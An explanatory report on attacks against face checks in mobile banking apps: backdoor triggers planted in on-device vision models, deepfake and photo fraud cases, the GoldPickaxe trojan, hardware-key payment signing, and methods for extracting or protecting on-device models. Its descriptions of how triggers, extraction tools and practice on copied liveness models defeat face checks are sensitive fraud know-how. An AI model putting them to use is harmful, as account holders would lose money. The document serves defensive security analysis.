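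A recent Spanish case shows how much control that can be. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that police arrested a man for allegedly trying 38 times to pass as 30 different people in live video checks. He wanted digital certificates, which people in Spain can use for legally recognised signatures. He allegedly had deepfake software, which puts another person's face on a live or recorded video, and a custom lighting rig that imitated the security features of identity documents. The software glitched for a moment and exposed his real face. Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy* describes a simpler method in the Brazilian municipality of Barueri, where a suspect allegedly attached large cutouts of victims' photos to a dummy, used it to pass the face checks on their mobile banking accounts, and applied for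 loans.

A bank guided by the general claim might concentrate on hiding the model file and neglect the camera. For age estimates and card-fraud checks, too, the user is often the one with a reason to cheat.

### A face, a stop sign and a banknote

Li and colleagues altered the models inside three Android apps. Each app worked much as before until a chosen mark, the trigger, came into view, and then gave the wrong answer the researchers had picked. All three attacks were laboratory demonstrations, and they rate very differently under the procedure.

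The face-login app recognised a person holding a handwritten sign as someone else. To set up such an attack, an attacker runs the app's own model on a photo of the owner to get the owner's face embedding. The altered model then returns that embedding for anyone holding the sign, so the similarity score is as high as it would be for the owner, and the app lets the person in.

The remaining checks depend on whose phone holds the altered app. If it is the victim's, the attacker must get the app installed there and later get hold of the phone. If it is the attacker's own, the attack needs no trigger, since no rightful owner uses that copy. But that phone doesn't contain the victim's enrolled face or logged-in account, so the attack works only if a server accepts the phone's report that the face matched. The attacker could then do anything the account allows. An independent check on the server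 could prevent this.

The traffic-sign app classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". It would then give the driver the wrong reminder, and someone could die if the driver didn't catch the error. But an attacker would have to get the altered app onto a particular driver's phone and put a sticker on a sign along the route, and there is no obvious way to make money from it. Li and colleagues warn that future apps might control a car's speed and direction directly, which would remove the driver's check. The same wrong answer would then deserve the highest rating.

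The third app, which reads banknotes aloud for people with visual impairments, identified a 20 euro note with a handwritten mark as 500 Hungarian forints, worth less than 2 euros. A user who trusted the app might hand over the note for something worth a tenth as much, although hearing an amount in forints in a euro country would probably make them suspicious. Since the attacker chooses the output, a dishonest cashier could profit more by giving a marked 5 euro note as change and having the app read it as 50 euros. Each loss would be small, but a user who never noticed the error would not try to get the money back.

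The triggers weren't fully reliable. Li and colleagues tested their trigger detector on photos that 30 volunteers took. It found an alert icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the photos that contained one, but a handwritten letter in only 58.1%. A missed trigger matters less to someone at a face login, who can hold up the sign again, than to a dishonest cashier, who may get only one chance.

Li and colleagues also ran their method on 116 apps from Google Play and counted 54 successes, meaning that the app still ran without crashing after its model was altered. The researchers did not have to get any of these altered copies onto a customer's phone.

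### Fraud that police and security firms have recorded

Criminals have stolen money by getting past face checks, mostly by showing false faces to the camera or feeding them into the software. Reports of these cases rarely make clear whether the model that made the mistake ran on a phone or on a server, so the amounts stolen are evidence about face checks in general.

Much of this fraud involves opening accounts and taking out loans. Ukrainian investigators found that a group had obtained people's personal data and made short deepfake videos of their faces, according to dev.ua's *Police expose group that applied for loans using deepfakes*. The group used the videos to pass remote identity checks in banking apps, then opened accounts and took out loans in the victims' names. At least 286 people lost a total of over 4 million hryvnias (a little under $100,000), or about 14,000 hryvnias each.

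In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, according to iProov (2026), which sells face verification. About 30 succeeded. The group had merged their own faces with the photos on the cards, an attack on both the reference photo and the live face check. Frank on Fraud's *AI Deepfakes Merged Scammers Faces On Stolen Identities* puts the group's loans and card purchases at more than $860,000, which would be about US$110,000 if the figure is in Hong Kong dollars.

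Two entries in the OECD's database describe similar cases elsewhere in Asia. *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a university student in Changsha who bought face-forgery tools online and used videos of moving faces to get past payment platforms' checks. His scheme took over 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) from victims' bank accounts, and he went to prison. *AI-Manipulated Images Used to Bypass Facial Recognition in Bank Fraud Scheme* (2026) describes a group in Japan that used manipulated or three-dimensional images to open accounts and obtain loans.

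The GoldPickaxe trojan collects face scans for this kind of fraud. The security firm Group-IB reported it in 2024 and attributed it to a Chinese-speaking group it calls GoldFactory. According to Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, the trojan posed as Thai government apps, asked victims to scan their faces and photograph their identity cards, and intercepted their text messages. The criminals used face-swapping services to turn the scans into deepfakes. The earliest traces date from October 2023, three months after Thailand began enforcing a policy on facial verification at banks.

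Despite GoldPickaxe's fame, the evidence that it led to theft is limited. Group-IB had not itself observed criminals using the stolen faces to enter an account, but the Thai police confirmed that criminals were installing banking apps on their own Android phones and using captured face scans to get past the apps' checks. In Vietnam, a person lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan requested by a malicious app. Group-IB thought GoldPickaxe was probably responsible but had no direct evidence that it had reached the country.

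The trojan is still in use. Zimperium's *GoldPickaxe Returns* (2026) reported a new variant in July 2026, and according to the Bangladeshi advisory, one sample listed 118 banking apps as targets. The trojan can also report that a face scan has failed, so that victims record another. The advisory gives an average loss of $1,700 per successful case, but that figure comes from Group-IB and covers all of GoldFactory's activities, including thefts that didn't involve a face check.

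GoldFactory also repackages real banking apps. Group-IB found more than 300 modified versions of 27 apps, with about 2,200 infections in Indonesia. The Hacker News (2025) reports that about 63% of the altered apps targeted the Indonesian market. Android's signature check would block the criminals from silently replacing the original app, so they persuade victims to install the altered one. They phone victims, posing as officials or the electricity company, and tell iPhone owners to borrow an Android phone from a relative. The added code hides signs of remote control, fakes the app's signature and reads the account balance. Group-IB's list of its functions doesn't include any change to a neural network, which criminals have little need for when they already control the app and can watch its owner log in.

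Some frauds don't involve a face check. In the Netherlands, callers using AI-generated voices persuaded people to install an app and hold their bank cards against the phone, according to SC Media's *Dutch police arrest two men over AI-powered bank fraud scheme*. The app copied the card data, and 170 victims lost about €380,000 in three weeks, far more than the Ukrainian group took with its deepfakes.

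Larger totals are often estimates. Group-IB puts the cost of GoldFactory's fake Indonesian tax app and related impersonations at $1.5 million to $2 million, including banks' costs for investigation and customer support. It reached this figure by applying the infection rate among its own clients' users to the whole population. Group-IB gives that rate both as 0.025% and as 2.5 devices per 1,000, which is ten times as high. The thefts in this campaign relied on screen recording and remote control of the victim's phone, so even a correct total wouldn't measure the cost of mistaken face checks.

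## Choosing where the face check runs

How far a fraudster gets depends heavily on where the face check runs. On his own phone, he can alter the app, the model file and the images from the camera, but he can't alter a server or copy a key locked inside somebody else's phone. A developer has three options. The app can use the built-in face unlock supplied by the phone's maker, contain its own model (an app-embedded face check), or capture the face and have a server compare it (server-side face matching).

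| | Built-in face unlock | App-embedded face check | Server-side face matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reference face is | The phone (in isolated hardware on the better ones) | The app's own storage | A server |
| What a match shows | Someone enrolled on this phone is present | The face resembles the one the app enrolled | The face resembles an identity document or the company's records |
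| Main strength | A match can release a key that the app can't copy | Works offline on any phone with a camera | The fraudster can't touch the model, the threshold or the reference |
| Main weakness | Many phones accept a photo | Whoever holds the phone can alter every part of it | The phone supplies the images |
| Suits | Logins and payments by existing customers | Low-stakes checks, shared devices | Opening accounts, resetting PINs, moving to a new phone |

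### What a match can establish

With built-in face unlock, an app can confirm that someone enrolled on the phone is looking at it, but can't identify that person. Android's rules forbid phone makers from letting apps distinguish between enrolled faces, according to the Android Open Source Project. On an iPhone, an app receives only confirmation of whether the check succeeded, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. If a customer has let her husband enrol his face on her phone, her bank can't tell which of them approved a payment. A fraudster can also pass the check by enrolling his own face on his own phone, so it can't show that a new customer is the person on an identity card.

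Server-side matching can show this because the reference image comes from the document or the bank's records. The bank can also replace a poor model the same day and limit attempts across all phones. However, server-side matching needs a network connection, and the bank must ask customers to upload images of their faces and then protect those images. The server also has to work with whatever images the phone sends. Zhang and colleagues treat the phone as untrusted because an attacker may run the app on a modified operating system or special hardware.

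Researchers found server-side matching in 2,213 of the 43,422 Android apps they collected in May 2021. It was much more common in Xiaomi's Chinese app store (6.9% of apps) than on Google Play (0.6%), and financial apps used it most. About 95% of the apps with server-side matching relied on at least one of 14 leading software kits, so most developers who choose this arrangement also choose a supplier.

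A face check embedded in the app is the hardest to defend because the app can't hand the decision to the phone's secure hardware. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Biometrics*, Android's key store, which creates and guards cryptographic keys, accepts only a strong built-in biometric or the screen lock as proof that the user is present. A developer can keep a key there and use it after the app's own model finds a match, but ordinary app code then controls when the key is used, and an attacker may be able to change that code.

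Running the app's own face recognition model on the device still makes sense in some cases. A warehouse might want thirty workers to clock in by face on one shared tablet with an unreliable connection. Built-in face unlock can't tell the workers apart, and the tablet may not be able to reach a server. If a worker cheats the face check, they gain an hour's pay, which a supervisor can correct. The same design would need an independent check if it protected a bank account.

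Many apps need to run face checks in two places. A bank can use server-side matching when a customer opens an account, then her phone's built-in face unlock for daily payments, provided it checks her identity as strictly when she moves to a new phone as when she opened the account.

### A payment approved with a face and a key

The strongest way to use built-in face unlock relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them but not to produce them. Suppose a customer wants to pay a grocer $40.

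1. When she sets up the app, the bank establishes who she is by other means, such as an identity document and server-side matching.
2. The app asks the phone to create a key pair in secure hardware. It attaches a condition that the private key works only after a match by a biometric in Android's strongest class. The private key never leaves the hardware.
3. The app sends the public key to the bank with key attestation, which is signed evidence that secure hardware holds the private key. The bank saves the public key under her account.
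4. When she starts the payment, the bank's server sends a challenge. It contains the grocer's account, the amount, an expiry time, and a random number that the server has never used before.
5. The app shows her the payment, and the phone compares her face with the enrolled one in isolated hardware. By default, Android also requires a confirmation such as a button press, because a face can match when its owner merely glances at the phone.
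6. After the match, the secure hardware signs the challenge, and the app sends the signature to the bank.
7. The server checks the signature with the saved public key, makes sure that the challenge hasn't expired and that nobody has used the random number before, and then pays the grocer.

In symbols, the phone computes

signature = Sign(private key, challenge)

and the server makes the payment only if

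Verify(public key, challenge, signature) = true

If someone changes $40 to $400 after the phone has signed the payment message, verification fails. Resending the original message also fails, because the server has already marked its random number as used. This meets the Indian requirement for a proof unique to each transaction. The app should use one key for many payments, because Android limits how many keys an app may create in the key store and returns an error beyond that limit, according to Android Developers.

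### When the app receives only a yes

An app can use the same face unlock in a much simpler way that looks no different to the customer. It asks the phone for a face check, receives a success result, and tells the server to go ahead.

Suppose a fraudster has the customer's password and a copy of the bank's app on his own phone. He alters the app to report success whoever is in front of the camera. He needs no photo, mask or deepfake, and a better face-recognition model wouldn't stop him because his copy ignores the model. The server receives the same message that an unaltered app would send. If the bank requires a signature made with the customer's private key, altering the app doesn't help him, because that key is in her phone.

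An app can still rely on a simple yes from the face check for something that only affects the phone, such as hiding notes from a flatmate. A server should require the signature for anything it can grant or refuse.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the customer approved the payment. A thief who has her phone and can fool its face unlock can produce one. A fraudster who persuades the bank to accept a new key from his own phone doesn't need the customer's key, which is why steps 1 and 3 deserve as much attention as the payment itself.

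Malware is harder to exclude. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025), a large study of key storage in Android apps, points out that an attacker who has taken over the operating system can't copy a key out of secure hardware but can still ask the hardware to use it. Requiring a face match for each signature restricts this considerably. If the developer lets one match cover the next ten minutes, malware can sign its own payments during that time. Even with a match for every signature, malware might show the customer a payment of $40 while submitting one for $4,000 to be signed. Android has a feature that asks the user to approve a message on the screen and, when combined with authentication, can produce cryptographic evidence of the approval. Blessing and colleagues could read the setting in 26 calls to this feature, and only two of those calls turned it on.

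A thief who knows the phone's PIN could also try to enrol his own face. Android requires a phone to generate a new identifier for its strong biometrics after a re-enrolment, so the key store can refuse a key tied to the old identifier. The bank then has to identify the customer again before it accepts a replacement key.

An iPhone app can follow the same steps with a signing key in the Secure Enclave.

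### How many apps use secure keys

Blessing and colleagues searched the code of 486,234 free Android apps, each with at least 10,000 downloads, for references to Android's hardware-backed key store. Of the 159,241 apps whose developers had declared on Google Play that they collect sensitive data, 56.3% contained no reference to the key store. Only 5.03% referred to the secure element, a separate security chip that resists physical attacks better than a TEE on the main processor.

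Actual protection is probably lower than these figures suggest. A reference in the code doesn't mean the app protects its most sensitive data this way. Nearly 95% of the calls that set up keys came from third-party libraries, so some developers may not know their apps use secure hardware.

The settings of the keys give a better idea of how rare the payment design is:

| Setting | Share of keys |
|---|---|
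| Only for encrypting and decrypting | 92.31% |
| For signing or verifying | 5.60% |
| User must authenticate in some way first | 15.84% |
| User must authenticate with a biometric | 2.78% |
| App requests key attestation | 0.98% |

More than four-fifths of the keys that require authentication don't require a biometric. If a key also accepts the phone's PIN, anyone who knows the PIN can use the key. Developers who let a key stay usable for a period after authentication most often choose five seconds, but 4.45% choose an hour.

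These percentages count a popular library once for every app that contains it. They also cover apps of all kinds, including some that leave most of their cryptography to a server, so they don't measure the share of banking apps that sign payments with a hardware key. But they do show that an auditor shouldn't assume a banking app does this.

Blessing and colleagues also asked 10,000 developers why they didn't use the hardware. Only 42 replied, too few to represent the rest. Eighteen thought their app didn't need the hardware, 14 mentioned old code or compatibility with old phones, and three were worried about speed.

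Hardware keys are fast enough for payments. A payment challenge needs only a few hundred bytes, and the secure element on a Pixel 8 signed 0.1 mebibytes (about 100,000 bytes) in about 1 second. Larger data took much longer. Signing 4 mebibytes took 36 seconds in the secure element and 1.76 seconds in the TEE. Creating an RSA-2048 key pair, a common type, took 9.22 seconds in the secure element and 1.93 seconds in the TEE, but a customer waits for this only once.

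Compatibility is a more reasonable concern. According to the study, if a phone has no secure hardware, Android creates the key in ordinary software without reporting an error. A developer who wants hardware protection therefore has to check for it, and the bank's server can use key attestation to check independently.

### Android's three classes

Android sorts face unlock into three classes, and a phone's class determines whether a face match can release a key. The limits below come from the Android Open Source Project's requirements for phone makers and its guide to measuring biometric security. Simple fakes (Level A in the rules) are broadly those that are cheap and easy to make. Elaborate fakes (Level B) take more skill or money.

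| | Class 1 (convenience) | Class 2 (weak) | Class 3 (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strangers accepted | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Simple fakes accepted, at most | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Elaborate fakes accepted, at most | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Matching in isolated hardware or software | Optional | Required | Required |
| Failed tries before the phone asks for the PIN | 3 | 3 | Up to 20 |
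| Longest time without the PIN | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Can unlock the phone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can give an app a yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can release a key | No | No | Yes |

The 7% limit for the strongest class is only part of the rule, which also allows elaborate fakes to succeed in up to 20% of attempts. In all three classes, the mandatory limit for any single kind of fake is 40%, though Android strongly recommends lower figures. The limits in the table must therefore be averages over several kinds of fake, and a Class 3 phone could be noticeably weaker against one mask than its class suggests.

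The number of tries allowed also matters a lot. Suppose a phone accepts simple fakes at the highest rate its class allows. If each try were independent, a thief with such a fake would get past a Class 1 phone within three tries with a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The probability would be about 49% for Class 2 and 20% for Class 3, but the rules allow twenty tries, which raises the Class 3 figure to 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Repeated tries with one photo aren't independent, and Android recommends a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures. Still, a bank shouldn't remove its payment limits merely because a phone belongs to the top class.

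Classes 2 and 3 must also prevent an attacker who has taken over the operating system from reading the stored face data or feeding in false images to pass as the owner. Class 1 has no such requirement. Liveness detection is strongly recommended but not required, although a face unlock without it would struggle to keep the acceptance rate for photos under the 7% limit.

The last three rows of the table matter most to a developer. Apps never receive a Class 1 result, so a phone with Class 1 face unlock offers a fingerprint or PIN instead, if the app allows it. A Class 2 check can only return a yes, which a modified app can fake. This limit dates from Android 9 in 2018, when Google stopped weak biometrics from approving payments that depend on a protected key, as Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* reported. These rules don't cover a face check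 built into an app, because Android assigns classes only to the phone's own biometrics.

### Face ID and depth

Face ID matches a depth map inside the Secure Enclave, which prevents many attacks that use photos, because a flat print or screen doesn't have the depth of a face. The pattern it projects includes a random element specific to each device, which Apple describes as a defence against both physical and digital fakes.

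Apple puts the chance that a stranger could unlock the device at less than 1 in 1 million with a single enrolled appearance, whether or not the owner uses the option to unlock while wearing a face mask. A second enrolled appearance gives a stranger another chance to match, which would raise the upper limit to about 2 in 1 million. Apple warns that the chance is higher for siblings who look like the owner, and increases further with the mask option on. Apple's page gives no rate for imitations of the owner's face, such as a well-made mask.

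Face ID's check for open, attentive eyes makes it harder to unlock a sleeping person's phone, but the phone automatically turns this check off if the user enables VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, during initial setup. A developer of a payment app for blind customers should account for this, perhaps by asking for an extra confirmation.

The phone requires the passcode after five failed matches, a restart, or 48 hours without an unlock. It also requires the passcode if nobody has entered it for six and a half days and Face ID hasn't unlocked the phone in the last four hours. The owner can make the phone require the passcode by holding the side button and a volume button for two seconds.

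### How the Pixel manages with an ordinary camera

Google's Pixel 8, released in 2023, reached Class 3 without a depth projector. The earlier Pixel 7 was in Class 1, according to Android Authority. The two phones have similar single front cameras, as Android Central's *Why the Pixel 8's Face Unlock upgrade is a big deal* points out, but the Pixel 7 could use face unlock only for the lock screen. Pixel 8 owners can also use it to approve payments in Google Wallet and compatible banking apps, according to Google's *Meet Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro, our newest phones*.

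Google credits "new machine learning advancements" for the improved Face Unlock on the Pixel 8 Pro, according to Droid Life's *Pixel 8 Pro's Face Unlock is the Minor Improvement I Love* (2023). The camera hardly changed, so better models for telling a live face from a picture are a plausible explanation, but Google's phrase is too general for outsiders to evaluate the method.

Class 3 also requires the phone to protect the images on their way from the camera to the matcher, so a better model alone isn't enough. On phones with a single ordinary camera, the Android Open Source Project lets the main operating system read the images, for example to show a preview while the owner enrols, but it must not be able to alter them. Malware on such a phone might therefore see the owner's face, but it shouldn't be able to substitute a recording.

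The Pixel 8 Pro's face unlock relies on an ordinary camera, and Android Authority found in its own use that it doesn't work in the dark, against strong backlight or with sunglasses. Face ID works in total darkness because it uses infrared light.

In October 2023, a Pixel 8 Pro owner reported that his non-identical brother could unlock the phone every time. Meeting the Class 3 requirements doesn't rule this out, because the limit of 1 in 50,000 applies to randomly chosen people, and Android's test protocol for faces uses photos, videos and masks of the owner, with no separate test of people who resemble the owner. Android Authority (2023) wrote that this should not have happened with a Class 3 system, but noted that it had found only one such report.

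### What a printed photo still opens

Which? tested 208 phones between October 2022 and March 2026 and unlocked 133 of them (64%) with a printed photo. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Speight.

The apparent improvement in the last figure, a drop of nine percentage points, could easily come from which models Which? happened to choose, because it tested only 208 phones over nearly three and a half years, or about 60 a year. The 2025 figure is still worse than the 2023 one. The percentages are also shares of the models tested, so they don't show how many phones in use a photo would unlock, or how often a photo works on a phone that fails the test.

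Apple's iPhones, the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, and some of Honor's "Pro" models with three-dimensional face recognition passed, meaning that they rejected a printed photo. This does not show that they would reject a good mask.

Brand and price are poor guides to the security of face unlock. Other Honor phones failed, and so did Samsung's expensive Galaxy S25 series, only a year older than the S26. Using Android to check whether the phone has a Class 3 biometric available is better than keeping a list of trusted brands. If the phone has a strong fingerprint reader but weak face unlock, the check can succeed, but an app that requires Class 3 will get the fingerprint reader.

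A phone that can be unlocked with a photo doesn't necessarily break Android's rules. Fairphone told Which? that its face recognition is in Class 1, which allows simple fakes to succeed in up to 30% of attempts. Android requires a Class 1 phone to disclose the risks if fakes succeed in more than 7% of attempts. Which? found that Motorola and OnePlus had released 27 models between them that a photo could unlock and that didn't, in its view, give an adequate warning, while Xiaomi warned users on 26 vulnerable models. Which? expects a prominent notice during setup that mentions photos and lookalikes, so a phone may fail its standard and still meet Android's.

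Most UK banking apps and Google Wallet refuse the weaker face checks, but recent Pixels meet the standard for payments using a flat image. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don’t detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* therefore goes too far in saying that banking apps and digital wallets no longer accept flat Android face recognition. An app with its own face check could also accept a photo on any phone, even one whose built-in face unlock is excellent.

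The bank's refusal protects the payment screen, but the thief can still use the rest of the phone. He can read text messages and email, open WhatsApp, browse the photo gallery and look through the Google Wallet history, which shows where the owner shops and the last four digits of her cards. The gallery may contain a picture of her passport and almost certainly contains pictures of her face, which could help someone open an account in her name elsewhere. A bank that refuses weak face unlock for payments should also refuse to reset a login based on a text message to the same phone.

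## Keeping the model from being copied

A banking app can use the phone's built-in face check for daily use and still include the bank's own models, for instance one that detects a live face when a customer opens an account. Researchers use the term model extraction for taking a working copy of such a model out of the app or the phone's memory. Whoever has the copy can run it on any computer.

Copying a model that performs a security check gives a fraudster unlimited practice at fooling it. This is a bigger problem than the theft of a trade secret, which is how companies usually see copying. If he tests fake faces on the real app, he may get five tries before it locks him out, and the bank's server may log every failure. With a copy on his laptop, he can keep trying without being locked out or noticed. If the copy processes 50 images a second, he can test more than 4 million a day. The app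 shows him only whether it accepted a face, but the copy gives him the exact score, so he can see whether a small change to his fake helped. With the model's weights, he can also calculate which changes to an image would raise the score fastest.

A copied model alone won't get an attacker into an account. It doesn't contain the owner's enrolled face, and the attacker still has to get a fake past the camera or into the software behind it. He also has to work out how the app prepares its images and what the model's outputs mean. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) consider this last step a real obstacle, but a smaller one for common tasks such as card recognition (*SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*).

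### Unprotected models in 46,753 apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, carried out the first large study of how well apps protect their models. The apps are now more than five years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, looked for machine-learning libraries and model files, and tested whether each file was encrypted by measuring its entropy:

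H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. A byte can have 256 values, and if all are equally common, H reaches its maximum of 8. Encryption makes a file look random, which pushes H very close to 8, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, so a model that the developer had only obfuscated (rewritten to make it hard to understand) counted as unprotected.

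| Store | Apps collected | Apps with on-device models | Share of those that encrypt models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| All | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

The other 602 apps, or 41%, had no protection, so anyone could copy their models by downloading and unpacking the apps. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unprotected, which works out to 65%, although the paper gives 77%. Many of the apps in the study used models for security, with liveness detection in 872 and face recognition in 294.

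Sun and colleagues then tried to recover encrypted models by running apps on their own phones and searching the memory. They report success with 66% of the protected apps, but of the 82 apps they picked, they got the model to run in 29 and recovered models from 18, which is 62% of the 29 and 22% of the 82. Many of the remaining apps required a local phone number or bank account, which would not stop a local criminal. The researchers also spent at most two hours on each app, so a more patient attacker might do better.

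The 18 apps used the same models as many others, so the same method would affect 347 apps. One supplier's liveness model appeared in 81 apps. Even if each app independently had only a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95^81, or about 98%. In practice, the apps use the same encrypted file, so anyone who gets past the encryption in one app has the model for all of them.

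The researchers contacted 12 major vendors and heard back from five. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

The study also estimated what a thief would save. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. Building a comparable model would cost about $772,000, but $725,000 of this is a year's salary for five engineers, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of the team.

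### Why a running model is exposed

Encryption protects a model file on its way to the phone and in storage. But to recognise a face, the processor has to multiply pixel values by the model's weights, which it can't do while the weights are encrypted with ordinary methods. The app therefore decrypts the file and keeps the unencrypted model in memory, where an attacker who controls the phone can read it without breaking the encryption.

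Sun and colleagues list 15 representative models that they recovered. In most cases, the decrypted model was still intact just before the app freed the memory holding it. Overwriting the model sooner would give attackers less time to copy it, but it has to stay in memory while it runs.

Extra layers of encryption have the same weakness. One lending app encrypted its models individually, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive. The researchers still recovered a model because the app had to remove every layer to use it. A malware detector left its model unencrypted but encrypted the description of the inputs the model expected, and the researchers read that from memory too.

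Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would in principle solve the problem, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for real applications.

### Reusing the app's own code

An attacker who can make the app run the model may not need to find it in memory. DeMistify, a tool from 2024, locates the model in an app and identifies the smallest part of the app's code needed to run it. It then generates scripts that call this code directly and can bypass licence checks. The app's own code decrypts the model and prepares the input, so the attacker doesn't have to understand either step.

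*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of research on attacks and defences by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), reports that DeMistify could reuse models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 62%, because running a model through its app is different from recovering the file. Either may be good enough for a fraudster who wants to practise on a liveness check.

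### Recovering a model from compiled code

Some developers use a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or GLOW to turn the network into machine code instead of shipping a model file. The network's structure and weights become part of a program, which makes the model harder to find and read, but researchers have learned to reverse the process.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. The tool first extracts the program's functions with Ghidra, a widely used tool for translating machine code back into readable code. A large language model then helps identify the calculation each function performs, such as a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. Finally, the tool runs the program on a trivial input and monitors its memory to find the weights and the order of the calculations. It uses these to rebuild the network in an ordinary format.

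The researchers tested 96 compiled programs based on 12 common networks. They recovered nearly identical models from the 88 programs whose weights the developer hadn't compressed to lower precision. For the eight compressed programs, the recovered model's first answer was right 72% of the time on average, and its first five answers included the right one 86% of the time. Compression therefore gave some protection, but an attacker may still be able to practise on a model that behaves much like the original.

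The tests show that a developer shouldn't treat compilation as a form of encryption. They used standard compilers and well-known networks, so they don't measure how often the method would work on a commercial app with customised code.

### The 16,500 models

In May 2026, Tsiatsikas and colleagues wrote that an earlier study had analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and "successfully extracted 16,500 ML models". Readers could easily take this to mean that 16,500 models were stolen.

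Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 app packages, dated 2020 to 2023 according to their conference slides. Using the detection tool from a 2021 study, they found about 16,500 model files in the packages. About 3,000 remained after duplicates were removed.

Only some of these were unprotected. The researchers could extract 48.81% of all the files in plain form, or roughly 8,000, and 33.83% of the distinct models, or roughly 1,000. The number of different models that anyone could simply copy was therefore about a sixteenth of the number in the review. (The paper also mentions 16,500 apps, but these belong to a 2019 study by other researchers, who found 211 models in them.)

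Even by the lower figure, about a third of the distinct models had no effective protection. The share the researchers could extract rose over the four years, despite greater awareness of the problem.

### Encrypting the file

The main benefit of encryption is that it prevents easy copying on a large scale. Attackers can unpack thousands of apps automatically, but to copy an encrypted model they have to run the app, get it to load the model and find the decrypted version.

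Nayan and colleagues tried the memory-search tool from the 2021 study on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, useful copy. Some apps blocked the tool from observing them, others never ran the model, and the tool often failed to find where a model began or ended in memory. These failures suggest that the attack takes more skill than the earlier success rate implies, but they don't prove that the models were safe, because the researchers tested only ten and had limited time.

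Encryption also adds very little delay. A Pixel 6 took 0.02 seconds to decrypt a 1-megabyte file with AES, a standard cipher. At that rate, decrypting a 5-megabyte face model would add about a tenth of a second when the app loads it.

Developers often handle keys and licences badly. Some ship them inside the app, where an attacker can find them and use them to unlock the model. The 2021 study found 60 cases in which different companies used the same model licence, including one shared by 12 companies, which suggests some companies had copied it. Keeping the key on a server and releasing it only to a genuine app is safer, but an attacker can still run the genuine app on their own phone and copy the model once the app decrypts it.

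### Disguising the structure and the weights

Obfuscation makes the model harder to understand even when an attacker has the file. ModelObfuscator renames the parts of the network, hides its parameters, and adds extra layers and false connections. Huang and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.67 between the obfuscated and original models, and a slowdown of only about 1%. However, the obfuscated model needs about 20% more memory and makes the app 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes larger, which is a lot for a face model of a few megabytes.

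Researchers later found that an attacker could undo much of this by watching the model run. They proposed DynaMO, which changes the weights in one part of the network and compensates for the change in another. As a simplified example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 3 and then by 5, so an input of 2 gives 30. If the developer replaces the weights with 12 and 1.25, the result is still 30, but someone who reads either weight alone gets the wrong value.

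DynaMO cuts the share of weights that an attacker can extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but uses 28.1% more memory. Any disguise of this kind has to leave the model's final answers unchanged, so the correct calculation must appear at some point while the model runs.

Obfuscation also doesn't prevent an attacker from using the disguised model as it is. In the example, anyone who copies both weights has a network that turns 2 into 30, and he doesn't need to know the original values. He can practise on it just as well by feeding it images and reading the scores. Obfuscation is more useful against a competitor who wants to understand or retrain the model than against a fraudster who only wants its answers. (MMGuard, which makes a model give wrong answers outside its own app, at least addresses this kind of reuse.)

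### Running the model in isolated hardware

A TEE can protect the model while it runs. The app stores the model encrypted, and only code inside the TEE decrypts it, where someone who controls the main operating system can't reach it.

Running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is slow because TEEs usually have little memory and can't easily use the phone's graphics processor, which 54% of the apps with on-device models in the 2021 study relied on. Designers must either bring more of the phone's hardware into the protected area or leave part of the model outside it.

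TZ-LLM runs a whole language model inside TrustZone, the isolation technology in Arm processors, and gives the protected code access to the phone's neural processor. Huang and colleagues report that, compared with running the model unprotected, the first word of an answer takes 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear and later words take 1.3% to 4.9% longer. These figures are for language models, so they don't show how a face check would perform.

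TensorShield finds the blocks of weights that matter most to the model's answers and keeps only those in the trusted execution environment (TEE). Much of the model therefore runs on the ordinary processors. This protects the model almost as well as running all of it in the TEE, and is up to 25.35 times as fast as earlier TEE methods. Preparation includes measuring the hardware, which takes between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes.

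Another tool, NNSplitter, keeps only 0.002% of the weights, or 20 in every million, in trusted hardware. Without those weights, the model's accuracy falls to 10%.

Protecting only part of a model can fail when the exposed part reveals the hidden part. Retraining a public model often changes its weights only slightly. The ArrowMatch attack compares the disguised weights outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) with the public model's weights and uses the resemblance to recover the private weights. A newer disguise resists this attack but makes the model about 46% slower than the same setup without it.

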